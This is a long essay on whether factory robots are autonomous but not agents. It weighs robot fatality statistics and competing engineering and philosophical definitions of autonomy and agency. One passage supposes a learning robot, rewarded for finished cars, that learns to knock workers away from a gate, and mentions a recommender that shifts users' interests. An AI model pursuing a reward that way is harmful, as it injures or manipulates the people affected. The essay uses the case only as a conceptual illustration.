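The claim that a factory robot's actions affect only the intended outcome is false if taken literally, because robots sometimes kill people. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted these deaths using the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, government investigations, news reports and other documents. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

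The search found 41 deaths, 32 of them in manufacturing, including 12 in the manufacture of transport equipment. Thirty-four involved stationary robots and seven involved mobile ones. Robots used for die casting or injection moulding accounted for six deaths, and welding robots for four. Thirty-two descriptions mentioned direct contact between the victim and a robot moving under its own power. At least 24 people died during maintenance on the robot. The descriptions of 17 of these deaths specified the work, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

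The true total is probably higher. Layne expected the keyword search to miss some cases, partly because the early descriptions were short and partly because nobody has a clear definition of a robot. The counts of particular circumstances are also minimums. Maintenance came up in 8 of the 19 deaths before 2005 and in 16 of the 22 from 2005 onwards, but the later descriptions were more detailed, so the work may not have become more dangerous. EHS Today, a workplace safety trade publication, reported an earlier figure from Layne's institute, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, of at least 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, which is more deaths in a shorter period. Different rules about what counted as a robot-related death might explain part of the gap.

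Layne also describes individual accidents from investigations, some from before the study period. The first known robot-related death in the United States happened at a car plant in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts struck a worker. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour. In 1984 a worker entered an automated die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. Another worker was looking for maintenance tools on top of a robot and died when the injection-moulding machine began its next cycle. A fourth was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed him.

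Robots also cause nonfatal injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to OSHA, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, along with measures to reduce finger amputations.

Chan and colleagues probably meant that, apart from the product, a factory robot has no effects that come from pursuing a goal. Factory robots have hurt people, but the accidents do not contradict this claim. Typically, a person entered the path of a machine, which then made a programmed movement that it would have made even if the cell had been empty. The harm came from the machine's mass and speed and from a missing safeguard. A falling crate can kill someone in much the same way without being an agent.

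An accident would count against the claim if the injury were part of the robot's method. For example, a learning robot rewarded for the number of cars it finished might learn that the line stopped less often if it knocked people away from the gate. Chan and colleagues mention a milder case, in which an algorithm trained to predict what users like can, depending on the training, shift the users' interests instead of improving its predictions. None of the accidents Layne describes resembles either case, although the people who wrote the descriptions were recording how a worker died, not looking for signs of agency.

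The 1979 death shows a danger of operational autonomy. The robot kept running for half an hour because it needed no operator and had no way to detect what had happened. That danger would remain even if every factory robot scored zero on underspecification.

The accidents refute the reason that Chan and colleagues give, at least as they word it, but not their conclusion. The reason would be a poor one even if no robot had ever injured anybody, because side effects are neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. A good builder may affect only the house that the client wanted and still be an agent, while a leaking pipe has many effects that nobody intended and is not an agent.

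Harms that are hard to foresee can still be a symptom of agency. Chan and colleagues note that a more agentic system has a larger space of possible solutions to search. In 2016, this led the Go program AlphaGo to play a move that confused human observers in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. People find it harder to foresee the effects of a solution they did not think of themselves. The harms that most concern Chan and colleagues are also widespread and slow to appear, such as the rise in US rents to which a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed, whereas a welding robot's effects are local and immediate. But Chan and colleagues concede that many delayed, society-wide harms involve no algorithm trained to act over a long period, so these too can occur with little agency.

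### No agency, or only a little

Chan and colleagues' claim that factory robots "do not have agency" is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They treat agency as a matter of degree. They list directness of impact among the things that increase it, and say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness. A highly autonomous robot should therefore have at least some agency, and a robot that needs an operator less often than another should, other things being equal, have slightly more.

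How much agency the welding cell has depends on how the four characteristics combine, which Chan and colleagues do not specify. Suppose, for illustration, that each is scored from 0 to 1. The welding cell might get 0.9 for directness, 0.4 for goal-directedness, and 0.1 each for underspecification and planning. A system that writes literature reviews might get 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5 in the same order. Averaging the scores gives the cell 0.375 and the review system 0.65, so the cell has more than half as much agency. Multiplying them gives 0.0036 and 0.168, so the review system has about 47 times as much. Saying that the robot has no agency would therefore be misleading if the scores are averaged, but a reasonable approximation if they are multiplied.

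The words "particularly in combination" suggest something closer to the product, as does the comparison with a principal and an agent. Chan and colleagues call it crucial that the two have different incentives and information and that the principal does not say how to do the task. A programmer who stores every weld position has specified almost all of how to do the task, and the robot has no private information or interests of its own. Directness contributes little to agency if the system has nothing to decide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* combines its pillars in a similar way, since a system that completely lacks one pillar has no agency, however much it has of the others.

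The best reply for Chan and colleagues is that "no agency" is shorthand for very little agency. Casper and colleagues, who later built on the four characteristics, use a threshold of this kind. They loosely characterise agentic systems as those that show a combination of the characteristics "to some significant degree", and they left out systems whose agency was not meaningfully higher than that of ChatGPT-4o. They did not exclude robots as such, since their index has a robotics category, but an ordinary welding arm would have fallen far short of the threshold.

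*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the successor to that survey, sets a stricter threshold. It draws on Chan and colleagues, among others, and requires a system to have all four of these abilities: to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals without step-by-step instructions, change its environment through tools it can choose, and adapt to new tasks. The welding cell largely meets the first requirement. It also changes its environment, but it cannot choose its tools, and it does not meet the requirements about goals and new tasks at all. Autonomy is therefore one condition for being an agent in this index, and a machine can meet it without meeting the others.

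If the claim is shorthand, it means that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have very little agency. This version is consistent with the four characteristics, and the objections about confinement and accidents do not refute it. It is weaker than the original wording because autonomy and agency are no longer fully separate. Making a machine less dependent on its operator gives it a little more agency, even if nothing else about it changes.

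One way to separate autonomy from agency completely is to leave independence from an operator out of the definition of agency. A robot could then run alone for a year without gaining any agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) goes in this direction. It classifies agents by whether anyone retains authority over the goals they pursue, and treats "operational self-sufficiency" as a feature of behaviour that any kind of agent may have. A self-driving car that can complete a trip alone is still a delegated agent, not an autonomous one, if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

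Chan and colleagues would have to drop directness of impact to do the same, and they have a reason to keep it. They study harm, and a system that acts without a person in between can do damage that nobody had the chance to prevent. Casper and colleagues likewise contrast a chatbot, which often causes harm only when somebody acts on its output, with an AI agent that can break into a website by itself.

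## The view that factory robots are automated rather than autonomous

The argument from the four characteristics assumes that a welding arm running without an operator is autonomous. Many engineers would call the arm merely automated, because they reserve "autonomous" for machines that have to cope with things their designers did not foresee. If they are right, the claim that factory robots are autonomous but not agents is wrong about autonomy, however agency is defined.

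### Factory arms and Mars rovers

The National Research Council's *State of the Art in Robotics* (2005), an appendix to a report on prolonging the life of the Hubble Space Telescope, defines automation as the ability to perform tasks and adapt to "a well-defined and predetermined class of variations", and autonomy as the ability to make decisions as a human being might. The Swindon welding cell closely fits the definition of automation. It ran a different sequence for each of six side frames, but somebody had listed the six beforehand. According to the Council, a factory robot needs very little autonomy once programmed, because parts arrive on schedule in known positions. The Council considers such robots closer to programmable looms and dishwashers than to the robots of science fiction.

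The Council contrasts factory robots with NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. People on Earth chose a rock and sent a command to drive to it, and the rover used its own sensors and computers to find a safe path. If something unexpected happened, it could stop and wait for new commands. The Council calls this combination supervised autonomy and judges that the rovers had significantly more autonomy than factory robots.

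Ranking machines by how long they run without an operator can reverse the order. A welding arm may run for a whole shift with nobody directing it, while a rover depends on people for each new destination. The two sides therefore disagree about which machines are more autonomous, as well as about where to draw the line.

The roboticist Robin Murphy (2019), in *Automation and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a textbook chapter, uses the same pair of machines and breaks the contrast into four aspects:

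| Aspect | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | The machine executes a plan, perhaps the same one forever | The machine keeps generating new plans |
| Actions | Engineers can model the system deterministically | The system is too complex for that |
| Models | Closed world: the model contains everything relevant | Open world: the model is only partly correct |
| Knowledge | Signals, such as a joint angle | Symbols or labels, such as "rock" |

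A welding arm with taught positions belongs in the middle column on all four. Murphy says that industrial robots do not sense or reason about the world, which is slightly too strong for a cell with part and clamp sensors. But those sensors only check for conditions that somebody foresaw. An arm that finds loose parts by camera is a mixed case, because it measures where each part lies and computes a new movement, though usually for parts that somebody has already described to it. Murphy expects most designs to mix the two approaches.

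On a web page, *Autonomy*, Murphy compares the difference to the choice between Cartesian and spherical coordinates. This understates the difference, because two coordinate systems can describe the same point, whereas a welding arm cannot do a rover's job. Murphy's slides explain why new software may not be enough to convert one into the other. An autonomous robot needs rich sensing, and a body built without it may have no room or power for more sensors. On the web page, Murphy also calls the fly-ball governor, the spinning weights that regulated early steam engines, autonomous because it worked without human intervention. Although Murphy teaches the distinction, this example slips back into the operator-based sense, since a governor is plainly automation by the four aspects.

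The Royal Academy of Engineering, in a 2009 report on autonomous systems, sorts machines into four grades of human control: controlled, supervised, automatic and autonomous. It classes a programmed lathe "or other industrial machinery" as supervised, because it does what an operator has instructed, and a lift as automatic. It reserves "autonomous" for systems that adapt and learn. This places factory machinery one grade below a lift, which seems too low for a robot cell that runs unattended all night.

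### Whose knowledge does the work

It matters that somebody foresaw the situation because, as Russell and Norvig argue in their textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. In the welding cell, people supplied nearly all the knowledge, and the robot's perceptions contribute little more than yes-or-no answers.

In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), the roboticist Luc Steels started from biology and related a system's intelligence to whether its behaviour helps to maintain the system. According to the summary in *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, by the computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, Steels held that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also be able to form and adapt its behaviour while it operates. Most robots meet only the first condition, so they are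 not independent of their designers' control.

This view contradicts Lin, Bekey and Abney, who refused to count programming as external control because then no machine could be autonomous. Russell and Norvig's version withstands that objection better than Steels's because it treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Every machine starts with knowledge from its designers, but one that learns can come to rely on it less, while the welding arm's reliance on it never decreases.

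Bekey may have held this view. He wrote in his 1998 article that manufacturing manipulators were not autonomous agents, even if they had some adaptability.

### Goals multiplied by uncertainties

In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, the control engineer Panos Antsaklis (2020) turned the idea of coping with the unforeseen into a measure. He calls a system autonomous with respect to a specified set of goals and uncertainties if it can reach all of those goals without outside help, however many of the uncertainties it meets. The same machine may therefore be autonomous for one set of goals and not for another, just as a solution may be optimal for minimising one quantity and not another.

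The uncertainties can lie outside the system, such as hills and gusts of wind for a car's cruise control, or within it, such as a cold engine. If there were none, engineers could program every action in advance. Antsaklis compares an airport train with a car in city traffic. Both carry people from one point to another, but a self-driving train is far easier to build because rails and closed tracks remove most of what could go wrong.

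The level of autonomy, L, is then a product:

L = G × U

G measures the number, importance and complexity of the goals that the system achieves. U measures the number, size and frequency of the uncertainties under which it achieves them. The definition does not depend on how the system handles those uncertainties. Antsaklis regards intelligence as one means to autonomy and leaves it out of the definition.

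The scores below, on scales from 0 to 10, are invented to show how the measure works, and so are the running times.

| Machine | G | U | L | Hours between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm with taught positions | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 200 |
| Camera-guided arm that picks parts from a bin | 4 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Mars rover | 6 | 7 | 42 | 24 |

The calculation does not use the last column. If the plant doubled the welding arm's run to 400 hours under the same conditions, L would still be 1.5. Antsaklis assumes that an autonomous system can keep performing over a significant period, but this is a condition for using the measure, and a longer period does not raise L. To raise the arm's level, engineers would have to make it cope with more. If they added a sensor that could find the metal after the fixture had shifted by a few centimetres, and U rose to 1, L would double to 3, even if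 the sensor broke down so often that the arm needed more help than before.

The welding arm meets Antsaklis's definition of autonomy for the goal of welding clamped frames under the small uncertainties that remain in the cell. But its level of autonomy is very low, which is enough to contradict the claim that such robots are highly autonomous.

A second version of the measure appears to bring the operator back. It replaces multiplication by U with division by I, a measure of the outside interventions that the system needs:

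L = G / I

Antsaklis treats the two versions as equivalent by assuming that I × U = 1, so a system that copes with more uncertainty needs proportionally less help. With the scores above, the welding arm would have an I of 2 and the rover about 0.14. Someone who counted only what operators do during a run might give the arm an I of 0.1 and the rover 2. The arm's level would then be 30 and the rover's 3, which reverses the ranking.

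The equivalence breaks down because the welding arm can cope with hardly any uncertainty and needs little help only because it meets hardly any. Counting the preparation of the cell as intervention would repair the formula, but whether it counts depends on where the system ends, a problem that Bekey's phrase about external control also raised. Antsaklis allows interventions to come from other engineered systems as well as from people, so if the system is the arm alone, the clamps intervene every time they put the metal where the program expects it. If the system is the whole cell, the clamps are part of it and so do not intervene.

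Multiplying the two scores also hides differences between systems. A buoy that holds its position in almost any weather might score 2 for goals and 9 for uncertainties, while a plant that makes hundreds of products from perfectly uniform parts might score 9 and 2. Both have a level of 18, although they would fail in different ways and need different safeguards. The product of the scores also doesn't show which uncertainties a system can handle for each goal. For example, a rover can drive over unfamiliar ground but relies on people to choose scientifically interesting rocks.

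The result also depends heavily on the scales. Six variants of a side frame with at least 20 spots each could count as 120 separate goals, which would give the welding arm a level of 60, above the rover's 42. Antsaklis suggests using entropy, a standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, for U, but offers no comparable unit for goals.

His own example shows how much the score depends on the choice of scale. He applies the measure to the car industry's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 for none to 5 for full autonomy, and sets G at 10 throughout. If U rises from 0.1 at level 0 through 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 10 at level 5, a level 4 car scores 80. If the score is based instead on interventions, which fall from 10 through 8, 6, 4 and 2 to 0.1, the same car scores 5. Both scales run from 1 to 100 and put the cars in the same order, but a level 4 car is nearly fully autonomous on the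 first and barely autonomous on the second. The measure is most useful for comparing two machines with the same goals, where only U has to vary.

### Autonomy as setting one's own goals

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and some authors apply this original meaning to machines. Somebody else chose the rover's mission, so on this stricter view the rover, like the welding arm, lacks autonomy no matter how much disturbance it can handle.

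Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, worked out the view in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. They define three kinds of thing, each a subset of the one before:

- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to be brought about.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, a desire or preference that can lead it to generate or adopt goals.

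In this sense of "agent", the goal can belong to somebody else and need not be represented anywhere in the machine. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, and becomes a mere object again when nobody has a use for it. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is an agent because its design gives it a goal. Even the textbook sense of "agent" is stricter, because it requires sensing, and a cup senses nothing.

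A motivation differs from a goal because it does not describe a state of the world. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno imagine a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement (defined in terms of fitting tyres), hunger (which concerns its power supply) and self-preservation. Normally it sets itself the goal of fitting the next tyre. When its power runs low, it may drop that goal and recharge, and when it is about to overheat, it may decide to pause. They call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals from outside.

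Chan and colleagues describe a factory robot that is autonomous but not an agent. Luck and d'Inverno define every autonomous thing as an agent, so that combination is impossible in their scheme. They classify an ordinary welding arm as an agent without autonomy.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) instead treats agents as a subset of autonomous systems. In its scheme, all autonomous systems pursue goals they were given, but agents can also develop new goals along the way. Nearly the same ability counts as autonomy in one scheme and agency in the other, so much of the dispute over which term is broader is verbal. A welding arm would lack this ability under either scheme.

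The difference between a motivation and an ordinary rule is harder to define. A programmer could write "if the battery is below 20 per cent, recharge", and the tyre robot would behave much the same. The welding robot has its electrode tips cleaned between bodies and stops when a check fails, which looks a little like self-preservation. Luck and d'Inverno would presumably answer that it has no preferences from which these actions follow. But they do not explain how motivations generate goals, and without that explanation the two kinds of robot are hard to tell apart. They also insist that autonomy does not come in degrees, so a borderline case cannot count as slightly autonomous.

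In the later paper *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luck and d'Inverno keep the all-or-nothing view as theory but accept independence, which comes in degrees, as a workable approximation in practice. They also warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in a tank or a missile.

### Autonomy as the absence of anyone in charge

In September 2026, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposed a test of autonomy based entirely on factors outside the machine. An agent is autonomous only if nobody holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation from which its behaviour on somebody's behalf originates. The source of its goals does not matter, so an agent whose builder gave it all its goals and then gave up authority over them is autonomous. Ownership does not settle the question either, because an owner may be able to shut an agent down without having any mandate over what it pursues.

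The test classifies the tyre robot differently from Luck and d'Inverno. The robot generates its own goals, but a factory that set its task and can withdraw it still holds a mandate, so the robot is delegated. The welding arm is not an agent under the proposal, which has a separate minimum for agency that includes weighing what matters in the present situation. A machine that replays stored positions does not do this. The arm is therefore a "delegated system", in the same class as a thermostat, whose temperature setting counts as a minimal mandate.

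The test is useful as a guide to responsibility because it directs attention to whoever can revoke the authorisation. But it gives odd results as an account of what a machine can do. A capable robot could become autonomous because the company that held its mandate dissolved, even if its hardware, program and work stayed the same.

### Looking after itself and being left alone

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues trace some of the confusion about autonomy to two everyday senses of the word. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when somebody can live independently. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. A machine can be self-sufficient without being self-directed, or the reverse.

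Bradshaw and colleagues again use Mars rovers as their example, here to illustrate what they call under-reliance, in which a machine is more self-sufficient than self-directed. NASA did not fully trust the early rovers to act alone, and a failure would have been expensive, so a large team of engineers managed them closely. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is leaving a machine alone in a situation it cannot handle.

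The distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency explains much of the disagreement about factory robots. Operational autonomy is mainly about self-directedness, since it depends on whether anybody steers the machine while it runs. Murphy and Antsaklis focus more on what the machine can cope with, which is closer to self-sufficiency. A welding arm inside its cell is self-sufficient enough for its one task, so it is reasonable to trust it to run alone. If somebody moves the fixture or climbs over the fence, the arm is still as self-directed as before but no longer self-sufficient, so trusting it to run alone becomes over-trust.

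Bradshaw and colleagues therefore reject any single scale of autonomy, and their objection applies to Antsaklis's product as well as to a count of hours. Their own division between self-sufficiency and self-directedness is not entirely clear, though. They class Luck's view, that autonomous agents generate their own goals, under self-sufficiency, but choosing one's own goals seems at least as close to self-directedness.

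### The case for keeping the operator-based sense

Defenders of Chan and colleagues' usage can reply that people can check whether a robot runs without an operator. A plant's records can show how long a cell ran and how often somebody stepped in. Designers can use those figures to reduce staffing, and insurers and regulators can use them to see when nobody was in a position to stop the machine. Motivations and mandates cannot be observed in a robot's movements. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* finds that existing measures, including Antsaklis's, depend on knowing a system's intended goals and operating details, which an outsider who encounters the machine will not know.

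The University of Queensland's law school takes a similar position in *Autonomy*, a short guide for debates about regulation. It distinguishes autonomy in the philosophical sense, a standard that even people sometimes fail to meet, from autonomy in the engineering sense, in which a system performs a task without real-time interaction with an operator. Autonomy in the engineering sense is a relation between a machine and a person, so the machine's technical features alone are not enough to establish it.

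The guide then gives two ways to measure that relation. The first is how often people have to step in, and by that measure the welding arm is very autonomous. The second is the level of the instructions people give, and here the arm does poorly because its programmer enters every coordinate. Similarly, an aircraft is more autonomous if its pilot can tell it to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane than if the pilot must enter coordinates and altitudes. Observability also has limits, since somebody standing next to a rover on Mars would see no operator even though the rover has operators on another planet.

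A further reply is that every autonomous system relies on some prepared conditions. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that designers always build a machine around assumptions about its task and surroundings, and that even a simple machine can seem autonomous if the task and surroundings are narrow enough. They extend the point to people, noting that a US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, which depends on the rest of the Navy. Murphy likewise accepts that a robot in an open world cannot go beyond what it was programmed to do. If preparation ruled out autonomy, the rovers would not be autonomous either, since they also needed new commands when something went wrong that their software could not handle.

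This reply answers the claim that a welding arm has no autonomy at all, but it gives less support for calling the arm "highly" autonomous. If preparation is a matter of degree, the welding arm depends on more of it than almost any other robot, and this is partly why it can run unattended for so long. Feng and colleagues accept the equivalent result for software. They say that an AI agent that runs large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision may have high autonomy, while one that has more agency but seeks approval has less. Chan and colleagues can likewise call factory robots highly autonomous, as long as "highly" refers to how rarely anyone has to step in and not to what the robot could handle if its cell changed.

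## The views that make a factory robot an agent, or deny it both properties

A welding arm that counts as autonomous because nobody has to step in while it runs may also be an agent. Many computer scientists define agents broadly enough to include factory robots. Some philosophers and biologists define agency and autonomy so strictly that factory robots and most software have neither.

Two kinds of arm help compare the definitions. A blind arm replays stored weld positions. It senses the angles of its own joints but nothing outside itself. A camera-guided arm locates loose parts and picks them up. The Swindon welding cell falls between the two because it does a simple check on the fixture.

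### Anything that senses and acts

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators ("effectors" in the 1995 edition). The camera-guided arm is an agent by this definition. One of the chapter's examples is a part-picking robot with a camera and joint-angle sensors, judged by how reliably it puts parts in the correct bins.

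The blind arm is harder to classify. If the whole arm is the agent, its joint sensors measure only the agent itself, but if the agent is just the control program, the joints are part of its environment and the program does sense them. Russell and Norvig also say that an agent whose environment is completely known beforehand can act correctly without perceiving anything, although such agents are fragile. They compare them to a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest with a ball of dung even after somebody has taken the ball away. A blind arm does much the same when it keeps welding over an empty fixture.

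The difference between the arms shows up in what Russell and Norvig call the agent function, which assigns an action to every possible sequence of percepts, or sensor inputs. Written out as a table for T steps, the function has this many entries, where |P| is the number of different percepts:

|P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T

A blind arm senses nothing, so it has only one possible percept, and its table is the stored program, with T entries, one for each step. Two yes-or-no sensors allow four percepts, and ten steps then need about 1.4 million entries. For a car that drives for an hour using a single camera, the number of entries has about 250 billion digits. The size of the table shows how much the behaviour could depend on sensing, but the actual dependence may be smaller, since a short rule can fill in millions of entries.

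Russell and Norvig intend their definition as a tool for analysing systems, not for sorting the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand it. Describing the blind arm as an agent also helps little, because its list of positions already explains what it does. The description is more useful for the part-picking robot. The robot normally treats each part separately, but if a large batch of defective parts arrives, it should learn from several of them that defects have become more common.

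The case for a broad definition is that it gives engineers one vocabulary for every control problem. They can describe a taxi, an oil refinery's controller and a program that teaches English under the same four headings: performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors. They can also compare physical machines with software. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can assume constant lighting, familiar parts and only two possible actions, accept or reject. A program that searches internet news for its users has a much more complicated environment, although it has no body.

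This definition also counts very simple devices as agents. *Intelligent agents*, Russell, Norvig and Roli's lecture slides based on the textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. Factory robots are agents under this definition, but calling a machine an agent then gives almost no information about it. Chan and colleagues want a word for systems that find their own means to a goal, and this definition does not distinguish those systems from others.

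### An agenda of its own

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, then every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The system must also pursue its own agenda, and its actions must affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again.

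Franklin and Graesser accept goals "designed in by some other agent", so a system can have its "own agenda" without choosing its goals. It can also be an agent if a programmer scripted every movement, because they list "flexible", meaning that a system's actions are not scripted, as a property that only some agents have. Of the properties they list, this is perhaps the closest to what Chan and colleagues mean by underspecification.

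The two arms differ in whether their actions change what they sense. When the camera-guided arm lifts a part out of a bin, the next image shows a different heap, so the arm is an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition. The blind arm doesn't sense the weld it has made, so the arm as a whole is not an agent. Its joints may be agents, though. A motor turns each joint, a sensor measures the new angle, and a controller corrects any error. A thermostat works in a similar way, and Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats are agents. They also allow an agent to contain smaller agents, so perhaps a blind arm is a non-agent made partly of agents. They expected strange results at the extremes and thought their definition was too broad to be useful without further requirements.

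Whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. On this view, the camera-guided arm would stop being an agent if the lights were switched off. This makes some sense, because without light the arm can no longer do what distinguished it from the blind one.

### Autonomy as one condition of agency

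Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, list four properties that make up what they call the weak notion of agency:

- Autonomy: the system works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time.
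- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not only respond to events.

Autonomy is therefore necessary for agency but not sufficient, so a machine can be autonomous without being an agent, as Chan and colleagues describe. The blind arm is autonomous in this sense if replaying stored positions counts as controlling its own actions, but it does not react to its surroundings, take the initiative or communicate. The camera-guided arm reacts, but it probably lacks social ability. Wooldridge says in a later textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, that exchanging streams of bits is not really social ability, which involves negotiating and cooperating with others who may have different goals.

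The same chapter also defines an agent more loosely, as a computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. Only an *intelligent* agent needs the other three properties. Wooldridge accepts that any control system can be viewed as an agent under this definition, which would include both arms.

| Requirement | Blind arm | Camera-guided arm | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
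| Senses and acts | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Has its own agenda and affects what it senses later | No, but its joint controllers may | Yes, with the lights on | Yes |
| Has all four properties of the weak notion | No | Probably not | No |
| Acts autonomously to meet its design objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wooldridge's account of procedures explains why the camera matters better than any of these labels do. A programmer writes a procedure to achieve a goal and assumes that certain conditions will hold. In a welding program, the goal is a row of finished spots and the main assumption is that the metal is in the right place. If the metal moves out of place during the run, a machine that carries on regardless will fail. The camera-guided arm can detect some of these movements and respond. Wooldridge says it is easy to build a system that only follows procedures or only reacts, and hard to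 build one that balances the two.

Wooldridge and Jennings also describe a stronger notion, common in AI research, in which people describe or build agents using concepts such as belief and intention. They quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current when it believes we want it to. But this explains nothing, since we already understand how the switch works. Describing the blind arm this way explains nothing either, since a technician can read its program position by position.

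### Acting for reasons

On the standard philosophical account, an agent acts intentionally and for reasons. A human welder squeezes the trigger because she wants the joint to hold and believes that a weld will hold it. A robot's welding gun closes because its program has reached the instruction to close it, and the reason for the weld is the engineers' rather than the robot's.

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that it is hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency when human intentional action is the model. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* also objects that requiring beliefs and desires excludes most animals as well as machines. It adopts the idea that an agent is something that things can be "up to". For example, it is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair.

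By this standard a Mars rover is not an agent, because it is not up to the rover whether or how it explores. The claim about how it explores is a little harsh, because a rover can find its own path to a rock. But people decided beforehand how the rover would choose that path, just as they decided how the camera-guided arm would choose its movements. Nothing seems to be up to the blind arm.

### Norms of its own

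In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use bacteria instead of people as their model. They count a system as an agent if and only if it meets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that a system distinguishes itself from its surroundings without an observer having to draw the boundary. A bacterium does this because its chemical reactions continually produce the parts and membrane that keep those reactions going. A gas in a container lacks individuality because only the container holds it together.

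Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits but is not the agent. The system need not supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. But it must sometimes change the conditions of the interaction. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

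dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p ∈ Q

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. The functions F and G describe how each changes in response to both, under a set of conditions Q. The third equation adds the asymmetry that, over some period T, the system changes p, which is part of those conditions. A person diving into the sea and a person falling off a cliff move almost identically on the way down, but the diver's own muscles changed the conditions by ending her contact with the ground.

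Normativity means that the system regulates the interaction by norms that come from itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because they follow no such norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

The welding arm comes closest to meeting the second condition, because closing the gun changes the conditions so that current can flow. But Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that a subsystem which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint. A stored program seems to be such a subsystem.

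The arm fails the other two conditions more clearly. Barandiaran and colleagues say that people usually call robots agents because the parts move as a single unit that does something an observer or designer finds useful. The observer still decides where the system ends. Engineers can treat the arm alone as the system or include the clamps and sensors, and nothing in the arm makes either choice the right one. The arm also has no norms of its own. If it misses some of its 22 spots, it fails by the plant's standard, but the arm itself loses nothing. The plant can switch it off on Friday and restart it on Monday, whereas a bacterium usually dies if its metabolism stops.

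These conditions exclude much more than welding arms. Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function someone else has fixed. This would rule out a robot planner trained by reinforcement learning, however inventive its plans were. In their account, being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, because self-sustaining habits or patterns of brain activity might also form the right kind of organisation. They think researchers could explore this possibility with robotic models. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) later traced agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

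One of their arguments for the individuality condition is that if an observer has to pick out each agent, somebody else has to pick out the observer, and so on without end. This shows at most that some individuals must exist without an observer's help, not that every agent must be one of them. They also concede that modellers often choose whether to treat something as a changed condition or an ordinary variable, so their second condition still depends partly on an observer.

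Barandiaran and colleagues call a self-sustaining organisation of this kind autonomous because it produces both a self and its norms. Their definition of agency requires autonomy in this sense, which the welding arm lacks no matter how long it runs without an operator.

### Governing oneself

Immanuel Kant understood autonomy as self-government. According to *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, a Kantian autonomous agent governs its behaviour by rules it has made itself, which requires some form of consciousness. A welder who refuses to hide a crack because she holds herself to a rule against deceiving customers is autonomous in this sense. A robot that rejects cracked parts is not, because somebody else made the rule it follows. Beer and colleagues distinguish autonomy as self-government from the artificial autonomy that interests engineers.

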